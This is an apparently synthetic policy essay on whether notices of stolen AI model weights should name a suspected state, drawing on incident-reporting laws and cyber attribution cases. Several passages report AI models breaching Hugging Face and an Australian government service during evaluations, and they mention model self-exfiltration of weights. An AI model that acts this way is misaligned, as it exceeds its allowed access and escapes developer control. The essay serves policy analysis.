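# Whether notices of stolen AI model weights should name the suspected state

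## What a notice of stolen weights would say, and what naming a state means

A weight breach notice is a formal message from one state telling other states, or an international body, that someone has stolen or leaked the weights of an AI model. The sender would normally be the state where the model's developer is based. No government appears to have sent one yet, and there is no settled practice for what it should contain. The hardest question is whether to name the thief. When the evidence points to a foreign government, the sender could be required, allowed or forbidden to name it.

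### Model weights and the state of their security

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. After training, they are stored in "what amounts to a single computer file", according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). Whoever copies the file can run the model without its developer, and for most purposes is in the same position as if they had trained it. Running the model still takes chips, but far fewer than training did.

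A state's main reason to steal a model's weights is to save the cost of developing the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than the open-weight models that anyone can download. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could handle AI threats, includes a scenario in which a state takes the weights of a very powerful model from an American company. It explains that weights matter because they condense everything expensive about a model, including the computing, the collected and processed data, and the refinements to the algorithms. A thief gets all of that at once and can, in some cases, use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

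Other states have their own reasons to want a warning, and one issued only after harm is confirmed would come too late. A thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that lead developers to release their models with safeguards, so a stolen model may have no safeguards. Its misuse would also be hard to recognise, because the developer may see the intrusion but not what happens to the copy, while a foreign government may see strange new cyberattacks without knowing that a model has been stolen.

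A government that is notified early enough can check whether its own developers have the same vulnerability, or ask cloud companies to look for the model on rented chips. It can do this without knowing who stole the weights, but it needs at least a guess about the thief to judge how widely they will spread. An intelligence service will probably keep its copy to itself, while a criminal gang may sell it or post it online.

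According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, although intruders had broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. No confirmed case appears to have come to light since. This is only mildly reassuring, because a theft may go unnoticed when the weights are copied rather than removed, and a developer that discovers one has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

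The defences are not strong enough to explain the absence of cases. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude. The reviews put both companies at or just below the third of five levels on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). The scale measures how well a company protects its weights against every route of theft, digital or physical. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and explains that a company at level 3 can keep out criminal syndicates but cannot reliably stop hackers who work for a government.

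People speaking under their own names also support the rating, which matters because anonymous sources alone are weak evidence. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that this is well below what it takes to stop an actor like China. Mehta (2026), who quoted her in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, added that Anthropic had conceded in its August risk report that its measures would not hold against sophisticated insiders or advanced government hackers. The gap may last for some time, because Rosen's remedies, which include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can access, would slow the companies' work on new models.

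Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security needs most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance, and better sharing of information about threats and incidents ranked second. These aims conflict over whether to name the suspected state, because deterrence requires identifying the thief, while a warning is most useful if it doesn't have to wait for that. The sharing that ranked second is also among AI companies, the rest of industry and government, whereas a notice would go from one state to another.

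### Which proposals provide for a notice between states

The nearest thing to an official channel is the one President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up in September 2026. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese State Council used almost the same words with "AI" in place of "SI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither sentence mentions stolen weights or perpetrators. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement gave few details. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents count, or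 what either side should do after an alert.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. That description would cover a theft of weights as well as a malfunction. But after a theft, the government receiving the notice may be the suspect. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported days before the agreement that the two governments were already working on alerts amid mistrust and accusations of AI theft, and Rosen had China in mind when she called American developers unprepared.

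In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Karson and Koh recommend a voluntary line between civilian agencies for sharing urgent technical facts. The emergencies they list for its use include frontier weights that "are stolen by non-state actors and proliferate uncontrollably across global networks". The channel "is not a venue for attribution", and clearly hostile incidents that one side attributes to a state should be handled elsewhere.

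Their reason is that political quarrels have repeatedly put older hotlines out of use. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The two countries' defence telephone link, which needs 48 hours' notice for a call, went unused during the row over a Chinese balloon in 2023. An accusation might also stop the other side from answering.

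Karson and Koh's distinction between state and non-state theft means that the sender has to form a view on who did it before choosing a channel. If Washington reports a theft to Beijing on the line for non-state theft, Beijing can infer that Washington does not suspect it. If news of a theft gets out some other way and Washington has not used the line, Beijing can infer that it is a suspect. The choice of channel therefore reveals part of what the notice leaves out.

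Other proposals provide for more general incident notices. The most concrete is *Incident reporting*, an undated policy memo on the United States and China, which would have each side report within 48 hours through secure national contact points. The report would include a model card (the developer's description of the model), the nature of the failure, whether the incident is contained, its impact, and the follow-up measures, but it has no entry for a perpetrator. The memo recommends keeping reports voluntary, confidential and free of penalties because the two countries mistrust each other. A theft notice on the same pattern would include the model's identity and dangerous abilities, the date and method of the intrusion, and whether the thief got a complete copy.

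In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with four functions, including working out notification procedures. Their summary mentions neither stolen weights nor culprits. The idea of a hotline predates the September agreement. In 2024 Lawfare published a proposal for an AI hotline to prevent accidental escalation, modeled on the American-Soviet hotline of 1963. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) calls establishing incident reporting procedures crucial. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that rivals could agree on a definition of an AI incident and on technical standards for protecting weights. Those standards would help prevent thefts but not report them.

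The most ambitious plan is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and track AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview of the agreement that includes inspections and limits on research but no notice of weight theft.

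Of these proposals, only Karson and Koh's clearly provides for one state to notify another that model weights have been stolen, and it leaves the thief's identity out of the notice. None of the proposals appears to call for the sender to name the thief.

### Three possible rules

A drafter who wanted to settle the matter could write one of three clauses. The wording here is only illustrative.

- Require: "The notifying State shall name any State that it suspects of responsibility for the theft, and shall give its level of confidence."
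- Permit: "The notifying State may name any State that it suspects of responsibility for the theft, and its silence on the point shall imply nothing."
- Exclude: "The notice shall not name, or describe in terms that identify, any State suspected of responsibility for the theft."

Each clause has a foreseeable weakness. A government that would rather not accuse a powerful neighbour can get round the first by declaring that it suspects nobody, which is hard to disprove because suspicion is a state of mind. Under the second, recipients should infer nothing when a notice names no state, but they will draw conclusions anyway, especially if the same sender named a culprit last time. Under the third, the sender has to decide what to do with technical evidence. The addresses of the servers that the intruders used, or a sample of their software, can help other developers find the same intruders in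 their own networks, but can also allow an experienced analyst to identify them.

The clauses apply only to the notice, not to what a government tells the public. A state could name its suspect in a confidential notice to five allies and never repeat the charge in public. It could also send a notice with no name to every state in the world and accuse the suspect at a press conference the same afternoon, which the third clause as drafted would allow. How private a notice is depends largely on its recipients. A name may stay secret among a handful of allies, but a state that notifies an international body with many members has to expect a leak. The suspected state may also be among the recipients, in which case naming it accuses it directly and shows it how much the victim has found out.

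Each of the three rules can apply to the first notice, to later updates, or to both. A first notice goes out when the developer has just found the intrusion, and an update can follow weeks or months later, once investigators have done their work. In the meantime, they may learn that no state was involved. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported a security incident. The following week OpenAI disclosed that its own unreleased models had caused it during a test of their hacking skills, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). If a government had been required to name a suspected state in those first days, any name it gave would have been wrong. A treaty could exclude names from the first notice and require them in later updates.

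### What it means to name a state

Attribution means identifying who carried out an operation. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a study by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes three kinds. Technical attribution uses forensic tools to establish where an operation came from, how it worked and what infrastructure it ran on. Political attribution is a government's declaration of who was responsible, which often rests on intelligence or strategic judgement and need not meet any legal standard. Legal attribution assigns the act to a state under the law of state responsibility.

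Political and legal attribution differ in what they allow the victim to do. A wronged state may sometimes take countermeasures, meaning acts that would otherwise be unlawful, against the state responsible. As Chen and colleagues stress, a political declaration cannot justify these by itself, because they require a wrongful act that the law assigns to that state. Naming a state in a notice of stolen weights would nearly always be political attribution. The sender would be declaring a suspicion based on some technical evidence. The notice alone would not entitle anyone to take countermeasures, though the suspected state might not recognize that distinction.

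A name can also be more or less specific. The table lists five accusations for an imaginary theft, from least to most direct.

| What the sender names | Specimen wording | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A threat group | "The intrusion matches earlier ones by Group 14." | Who employs the group, if anyone does |
| A territory | "The intruders worked from State X." | Whether anyone in X's government knew |
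| A company | "A firm in State X took the weights." | Whether the firm acted for itself or on orders |
| A state's knowledge | "The government of State X knew of the theft and let it happen." | Whether it asked for the theft or received the weights |
| A state organ | "State X's intelligence service took the weights." | How high up the order came from |

A threat group is a label that analysts give to a set of intrusions they believe share an operator. They can use it without knowing who employs the operator, so naming a threat group is the least committal step on the list. But if newspapers have linked Group 14 to State X for years, everyone who follows the subject will take a notice that mentions Group 14 to mean State X. A drafter of the third clause would have to decide whether such a notice breaches it.

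The middle steps matter because states often work through others. Chen and colleagues mention hacker collectives that share a government's ideology and cyber militias that a government tolerates, and they consider operations by people outside the formal structure of the state the most common case. The evidence may then be good enough to identify the company but not to link it to the state.

A notice that correctly traces a theft to a country can become false if it goes on to blame that country's government. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, as EconoTimes reported. An investigator in Canberra could have correctly traced the intrusion to the United States and then to a company there, but nothing suggests that the American government was behind it. Readers often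 blame the state even when the accuser has not. In September 2026, three US agencies accused China-based companies of distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) identified the accused as companies, but its headline accused the country.

The sender can attach a confidence level, a stated degree of certainty, at any step. American intelligence agencies use three levels. High confidence means that good information from several sources supports a judgement, though it may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible but not well enough corroborated, and low confidence means that it is fragmentary or comes from doubtful sources. In a joint assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, which the US government published in January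 2017, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency all judged that Vladimir Putin and his government had wanted to help Donald Trump's chances by discrediting Hillary Clinton. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgement, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

British officials more often use words of probability. "Highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent on their government's scale. Probability is different from the strength of the evidence, since an analyst can think a conclusion probable and still regard the evidence as thin. A notice sent to many countries would need one scale, or recipients would read the same phrase differently.

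Confidence usually falls as the accusation gets more direct. An honest notice might therefore say, "We have high confidence that Group 14 took the weights, and low confidence that State X's intelligence service directs it." The first specimen clause would require the sender to include the second half, because even a low-confidence suspicion counts as a suspicion. A drafter could instead require a name only at high confidence. That would keep weak guesses out of the notice, but it would also give a reluctant government an easy excuse for not naming the state, since the government itself decides when its confidence is high.

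## What existing incident-reporting laws ask about the perpetrator

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. OpenAI's executives told staff at a meeting that April but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it, and The Star ran the same story as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The executives reportedly saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign state.

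The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so this was not a theft of weights. No evidence appears to have come out that the executives were wrong about the culprit, but their decision rested on a guess that nobody outside the company had a chance to check. The FBI might have recognised the hacker's tools or servers from other cases. A lack of known ties to a state is also weak evidence, because states often work through people outside government. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a program manager, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

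A duty to warn other states could fail if it applied only to thefts by states. A government that preferred to keep quiet could decide that the thief was probably a criminal rather than a state, and other governments could not dispute this because they would not know about the theft. Existing reporting rules mostly avoid this problem because the duty to report depends on what happened, and the perpetrator's identity is at most one item in the report.

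### What companies must tell governments: CIRCIA and NIS2

Of the main reporting rules that might apply to stolen weights, only the U.S. Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) explicitly requires the reporter to identify the perpetrator. Under CIRCIA, companies in critical sectors must report a serious cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. Under the U.S. Code, the report must include "any identifying or contact information" related to each actor "reasonably believed to be responsible".

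CIRCIA's requirement applies only "to the extent applicable and available", so a company that has no idea who broke in can leave the field empty. A company with only a hunch can do the same, because a hunch is not a reasonable belief. CIRCIA therefore requires less than the specimen "require" clause for weight breach notices, which covers any suspicion.

The mention of contact information suggests that the drafters were thinking of ransomware, where criminals lock up a victim's data and leave an address for negotiating payment. The same wording appears in the Act's list of what to report after paying a ransom. A company might have only an alias and an email address, and the text doesn't require it to find out who employs the person behind them. But the wording also covers states, so a developer that reasonably believes a foreign intelligence service took its weights has to name the service.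 If its evidence only supports blaming a threat group, it can name only the group.

After the first report, the company must promptly send an update whenever "substantial new or different information" becomes available, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. That end point makes sense for ransomware, because the company eventually gets its systems working again. It makes much less sense for stolen weights, because the thief still has the copy after the developer locks them out and repairs the weakness. A notice between states would need some other end point, such as a fixed number of years or the date when the model is too outdated to matter.

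CIRCIA's reporting duty has not yet taken effect because it depends on a final rule that CISA was supposed to issue by October 2025. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, said the text was not yet public. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that, as of 10 November, the rule was still pending and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. The rule will also determine which companies must report, and so whether AI developers must. Congress told CISA to consider how likely a company is to be a target for malicious actors, "including a foreign country", which is an argument for covering AI developers.

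If CIRCIA had applied to OpenAI in 2023, and the intrusion had been serious enough to count, the company would have had to report it whatever its executives believed about the hacker, and that belief would have belonged in the report. CISA would then have had 24 hours to pass the information to other appropriate federal agencies, so the FBI could have seen it within about four days of the company realising what had happened.

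The European Union's NIS2 directive also requires companies to report quickly, but it doesn't require them to identify anyone. It covers companies in important sectors, including the cloud and data centre providers that might store a developer's weights. They report to a national authority or to a CSIRT, which is a team that a government designates to handle cyber incidents. Article 23 sets out three stages:

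- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, the company sends an early warning. Where applicable, this indicates whether the incident is "suspected of being caused by unlawful or malicious acts".
- Within 72 hours, it updates the warning and gives an initial assessment. It adds any available indicators of compromise, meaning traces of the intruder such as server addresses or malicious files.
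- Within a month of the 72-hour report, it sends a final report, which includes the likely "type of threat or root cause" behind the incident.

On the first day, a victim can hope to know little more than whether somebody acted maliciously, and even that answer may need correcting. Hugging Face, for instance, could reasonably have suspected a malicious attack in July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. If Hugging Face had mistakenly answered "yes" to the 24-hour question, it would have accused nobody in particular, so it could have corrected the answer in a later report without much embarrassment.

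NIS2 also requires states to warn each other. When an incident affects two or more EU countries, the authorities that received the report are supposed to inform the other affected countries and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, without undue delay. They pass on the type of information that the company had to provide, while protecting the company's confidentiality and commercial interests. The EU therefore already has official cyber incident notices between states, with no required field for the perpetrator.

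Article 23 does not forbid a government from naming a suspect, so in practice it works like the "permit" rule. The directive covers information about attackers separately in Article 29, which encourages companies to exchange "threat-actor-specific information" voluntarily, under arrangements that can limit who sees it. The directive is some evidence that a warning system can work without mandatory naming, but EU countries share courts and confidentiality rules, which would not protect a notice that also went to China or Russia.

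### What states must tell each other about a nuclear accident

States have a worldwide duty to notify others of nuclear accidents, set out mainly in the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Under the Convention, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) passes on the notices it receives. States adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union had acknowledged only after Swedish monitors detected the fallout.

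Under Article 2 of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must immediately notify the IAEA and the countries that the accident may affect. This first notice must give the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location, but not its cause. The state must then promptly provide the further information listed in Article 5, which includes the "assumed or established cause" as far as it is relevant to the spread of radioactive material across borders. The state needs to provide only the data "as then available to the notifying State Party", and must add to it at appropriate intervals.

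The word "assumed" means a state can't withhold its working explanation just because the investigation is unfinished. But reporting a cause doesn't require naming a culprit. If saboteurs blew up a reactor's cooling system, the state could report the loss of cooling without saying who planted the bomb, because neighbouring countries don't need to know that to predict where the fallout will go.

The same test would give a more complicated result for stolen weights. Other governments need to judge how far the weights may spread, so a sender might have to disclose that it thinks the thief is an intelligence service rather than a criminal gang. It would have to name the service's country only if that changed what the recipients should do. For instance, a government might reasonably want to know that the likely thief has attacked its hospitals or power stations before.

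The Convention also limits who receives the details. The IAEA sends the first notice to all its members and the other parties, but provides the details only on request. A state can give those details in confidence, which restricts how others may use them. Notices of stolen weights could work similarly, with everyone receiving a short warning and a smaller group receiving the suspected state's name.

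The nuclear comparison has a serious weakness, however, because a state reporting an accident is usually admitting to a failure at one of its own facilities. Stating the "assumed cause" may embarrass it but rarely means accusing anyone else. A state reporting a theft is reporting a crime against one of its companies, and stating the cause may mean accusing another government. The Convention is therefore better evidence for reporting provisional information than for naming suspects.

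### AI rules that mention stolen weights

American laws written specifically for AI contain little about thieves, and they leave out many thefts. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, counts unauthorised access to or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report such an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15-day reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

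Because of the injury condition, a developer would usually not have to report a theft by an intelligence service. If the service uses the stolen model quietly for research or espionage, the developer could not discover any resulting injury. Even if someone dies in an attack that used the model, the developer may never learn that its weights were involved. NIS2 has a lower threshold, because an incident can be significant if it is merely capable of causing severe financial loss or considerable damage to others.

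When a theft qualifies, SB 53 requires a report with the date, the reasons it counts as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The report has no field for the perpetrator. A developer could mention a suspect in the description but has no duty to.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered a theft of weights that hurt nobody if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 aligned the Act with California's, apparently including the injury condition. They also gave the state's Department of Financial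 Services broad rulemaking powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use those powers to ask for more detail, but the Act itself does not require reports to identify the perpetrator.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is better suited to weight theft. Developers sign this voluntary code to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the signatories. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, such as the exfiltration of its weights, to the Commission's AI Office. They then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

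Signatories must describe the chain of events and the root cause to the best of their knowledge. They might discuss the thief in doing so, but they don't have to name one. The code also covers self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to somewhere its developer does not control. There may be no thief in that case, which is another reason for any form to accept answers other than a person, a group or a state.

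| Rules | Deadline | Recipient | Required information about the perpetrator | Is "unknown" allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIRCIA (company duty not yet in force) | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, then prompt updates | CISA | Identifying or contact information on each actor reasonably believed to be responsible | Yes |
| NIS2, Article 23 | 24 hours, 72 hours, and a month after the second report | National authority or CSIRT, which may inform other EU countries | Whether the company suspects unlawful or malicious acts, then the likely type of threat or root cause | Yes, and there is no identity field |
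| 1986 Convention | Immediately, with details to follow promptly | Countries that the accident may affect, and the IAEA | No perpetrator field, but the assumed or established cause in the later information | Yes, if no information is available |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the urgent case | None | Yes, since there is no field |
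| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | None in the Act | Yes, since there is no field |
| EU code of practice | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | European AI Office | None specifically, but the chain of events and root cause | Yes |

### What changes when a state sends the notice

Most of these reports go from a company to a public authority in confidence. If a company names the wrong country in a CIRCIA report, the American government can check the claim against its own intelligence and discard it before any foreign government finds out. A state's notice to other states doesn't go through that kind of check. The recipients may act on the name, few will be able to verify it, and the accused government may receive the same notice.

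Domestic law can also protect a company from some of the consequences of reporting. The U.S. Code requires courts to dismiss a lawsuit based solely on the submission of a CIRCIA report, and under NIS2, reporting an incident does not in itself increase a company's liability. No court could give a government similar protection from the country it accuses, which can cancel talks or restrict trade without a court's approval.

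A naming requirement is also much easier to enforce against a company than against a government. CISA can request information from a company that fails to report and then issue a subpoena. Nobody can subpoena a foreign intelligence service, so an international body that asked whether the service suspected more than its government reported would probably have to accept the answer.

Company reports still pose some risk, because the company's guess about the perpetrator may end up in the government's notice. In the first few days, a government may know little beyond what the company tells it. The company has an interest in whom it blames, since blaming a foreign intelligence service can make poor security look excusable, and blaming a lone hacker can make an intrusion look too minor to report. A government that repeats such a guess should at least attribute it to the company, so that recipients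 don't mistake it for an intelligence agency's conclusion.

Several features of these rules would work as well between states. The theft itself should trigger the notice, whoever committed it. CIRCIA does exclude security testers acting in good faith at the owner's request, which is sensible because the owner has agreed to the intrusion. The sender should also be able to list the perpetrator as "unknown" and correct the notice later. A first notice could read, "Someone deliberately copied the complete weights on 3 May. We do not yet know who did it." Other developers could then start checking their systems, even if identifying the thief took months.

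The hardest part to adapt is the limit to "available" information. For a company this is fairly clear, since its records either contain evidence about the intruder or don't. A government may know exactly who stole the weights because it has a spy in the thief's ministry or is listening to its phones. The name is then available, but sharing it could expose the source. Few intelligence agencies would accept a treaty that required states to share all available information. But if states had to share only what they considered safe to release, any of them could withhold a name by saying that its sources were too sensitive, and the others couldn't check whether this was true.

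## The attack on Poland's energy sector: how long it took to name the attacker

Even a government with no spy to protect may need months to work out who attacked it. The sabotage of Poland's energy sector in December 2025 is a well-documented example. Investigators published much of their evidence, yet two experienced teams reached different conclusions about who was responsible. Most of the victims could see the damage the same day, whereas a theft of model weights might stay hidden for months, so investigators could have older and scarcer evidence to start from.

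### What happened on 29 December 2025

During snowstorms just before New Year's Eve, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, one of Poland's three national teams for handling cyber incidents, compared the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* because their only purpose was destruction. It concluded from technical evidence that the same attacker was behind all of them.

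At the wind and solar farms, the attackers got in through firewalls that were reachable from the internet and required only a password. They then disabled the controllers that grid operators use to supervise the sites, in most cases by loading corrupted software onto them. The operators lost contact with the farms, but these kept generating electricity. At the large heat and power plant, the attackers tried to spread a wiper, a program that destroys files. Security software stopped it after it started running on more than 100 machines, and the heating stayed on.

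The attackers also destroyed evidence by resetting the farms' firewalls to factory settings, and CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of them. The start date of the intrusion at the large plant is also uncertain. Someone stole passwords and explored the network there between March and July 2025, and someone did so again late in the year, but investigators could not fully confirm that it was the same attacker. If a thief erased an AI developer's logs in this way, the developer might be unable to tell whether the whole file of weights had been copied.

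### Ministers blame Russia

The Polish government disclosed the attack on 13 January 2026, 15 days after it happened. Notes from Poland (2026) reported that the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said "everything points to Russian sabotage". Two days later Prime Minister Donald Tusk blamed groups "directly linked to the Russian services".

Accounts differ on how sure Tusk was. The Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026) quotes him as saying that "everything indicates" these groups were responsible. Reuters' *Reasons to believe Russia behind cyberattack on Polish power system, PM says* (2026) reports that he said there were "many reasons to believe" it and that he did not want to speculate. RBC-Ukraine quotes him as conceding that there was "no hard evidence". The differences may come from translation, but a foreign government reading only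 one of these accounts could have badly misjudged the strength of the Polish case. A written confidence level on an agreed scale would have avoided this.

The ministers published no technical evidence at this stage. Outsiders could not tell whether the ministers were relying on secret intelligence or mainly on Russia's obvious motive for harming a neighbour that supports Ukraine.

They also gave conflicting accounts of the danger. Gawkowski said the country had come "very close to a blackout", while Tusk said the attack had never threatened critical infrastructure such as the transmission network. CERT Polska later supported Tusk on the wind and solar farms, finding that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped generating.

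### Why two teams named different Russian services

On 23 January, the Slovak security company ESET (2026) attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, a hacking group that the American and British governments have identified as a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Sandworm cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015.

ESET found several similarities between the wiper, which it named DynoWiper, and ZOV, a wiper used earlier against an energy company and a financial institution in Ukraine. ESET attributes ZOV to Sandworm with high confidence. It also compared the attackers' methods and targets with Sandworm's record, which includes earlier attacks on Polish energy companies. The Hacker News reported that ESET also knew of no other group that had used wipers against targets in the European Union. This last argument is weak, because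 it would lead an analyst to blame Sandworm whenever another group used one there for the first time.

A week later, on 30 January, CERT Polska gave a different answer. It started from the machines that the attackers had worked through:

1. It identified the servers and routers involved, many of which the attackers had hijacked from their owners.
2. It used commercial records of internet traffic to find other hijacked devices with almost identical characteristics.
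3. It compared this network with published descriptions of the networks that state-backed groups use to hide their location, and consulted threat intelligence companies. The traffic largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had described for a group called Static Tundra.
4. It checked the group's record. Static Tundra was known for its interest in energy companies and could attack industrial equipment, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before.

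Static Tundra is also known as Berserk Bear and Dragonfly, among other names. Analysts link it to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, which is separate from the GRU. CERT Polska listed the group's names without mentioning the FSB, so readers had to make that connection themselves.

CERT Polska also considered the kind of evidence ESET had used. It agreed that DynoWiper resembled Sandworm's wipers in its general design, but found the similarity "too low" to link DynoWiper to them. The script that spread the wiper used a technique familiar from Sandworm's tools but shared no code with them. CERT Polska said it could not conclusively determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

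ESET later suggested that another group working with Sandworm might have carried out the preparatory stages, which could make both answers partly right. But according to CERT Polska, the attackers used Static Tundra's network to deliver the wiper and damage a server's disks, as well as to break in. If Sandworm took part, it either used the FSB group's network on the day of the attack or supplied the FSB group with the wiper. Both are possible, but neither ESET nor CERT Polska published evidence of either.

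CERT Polska's evidence looks somewhat stronger, because it covers the attack from the break-in to the destruction and doesn't depend on how similar two programs are. But it isn't conclusive either, since a second group can take over or borrow a hijacked router.

The two teams did agree on the country. An analyst who thought Sandworm and Static Tundra each had a 45 percent chance of being responsible would have been 90 percent sure that the attacker was a Russian group. In late January 2026, naming the threat group was therefore riskier than naming the state.

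A theft of weights may provide less evidence of the kind ESET used, because a thief can sometimes copy a file with stolen passwords and ordinary software, whereas a saboteur has to run something destructive. Even when attackers leave their own code behind, it may offer little evidence of who they are. A second wiper, which CERT Polska called LazyWiper, destroyed the manufacturer's files. A language model had probably written most of it, and CERT Polska found nothing in it distinctive enough to help identify the attacker.

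### How Russian hackers posed as North Koreans at the 2018 Winter Olympics

Similar code can also be a false flag, evidence planted to make an operation look like someone else's work. Sandworm itself created the best-known example. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a wiper disrupted the Games' Wi-Fi and website and stopped some spectators from printing their tickets. Researchers at Cisco named it Olympic Destroyer three days later, but did not say who had made it.

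Other companies soon found similarities to the tools of several known groups. Some fragments of code resembled Chinese malware, and others resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group. The most convincing clue was in the Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to the programs they build. It records which versions of the tools a programmer used and how often, so it can work rather like a fingerprint. The Rich header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper exactly matched the one in a wiper that Lazarus had used.

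Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, became suspicious because the attackers' methods at a site they examined in South Korea did not match those of Lazarus. They checked the header against the rest of the program. According to the header, the programmer had used a Microsoft tool from 1998, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that tool came out. The code matched a 2010 version of the tool. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program into Olympic Destroyer. Kaspersky published this finding on 8 March 2018, 27 days after the attack.

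The main evidence against Lazarus had been forged, but that did not show who had forged it. Michael Matonis, an analyst at the American security company FireEye, found better evidence by tracing the attackers' servers and web addresses to an address that hackers had used against American state election boards in 2016. The United States later charged GRU officers over that operation. As in Poland, investigators got a different lead from the network than from the code.

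American intelligence agencies seem to have identified who was behind the cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics early. On 24 February 2018, 15 days after the attack, The Washington Post reported that unnamed US officials blamed the GRU and said it had tried to make North Korea look responsible. But the American and British governments did not formally accuse the GRU until 19 October 2020, 983 days after the attack, when the United States announced charges against six GRU officers. Most of the delay therefore had little to do with the time needed to find a suspect.

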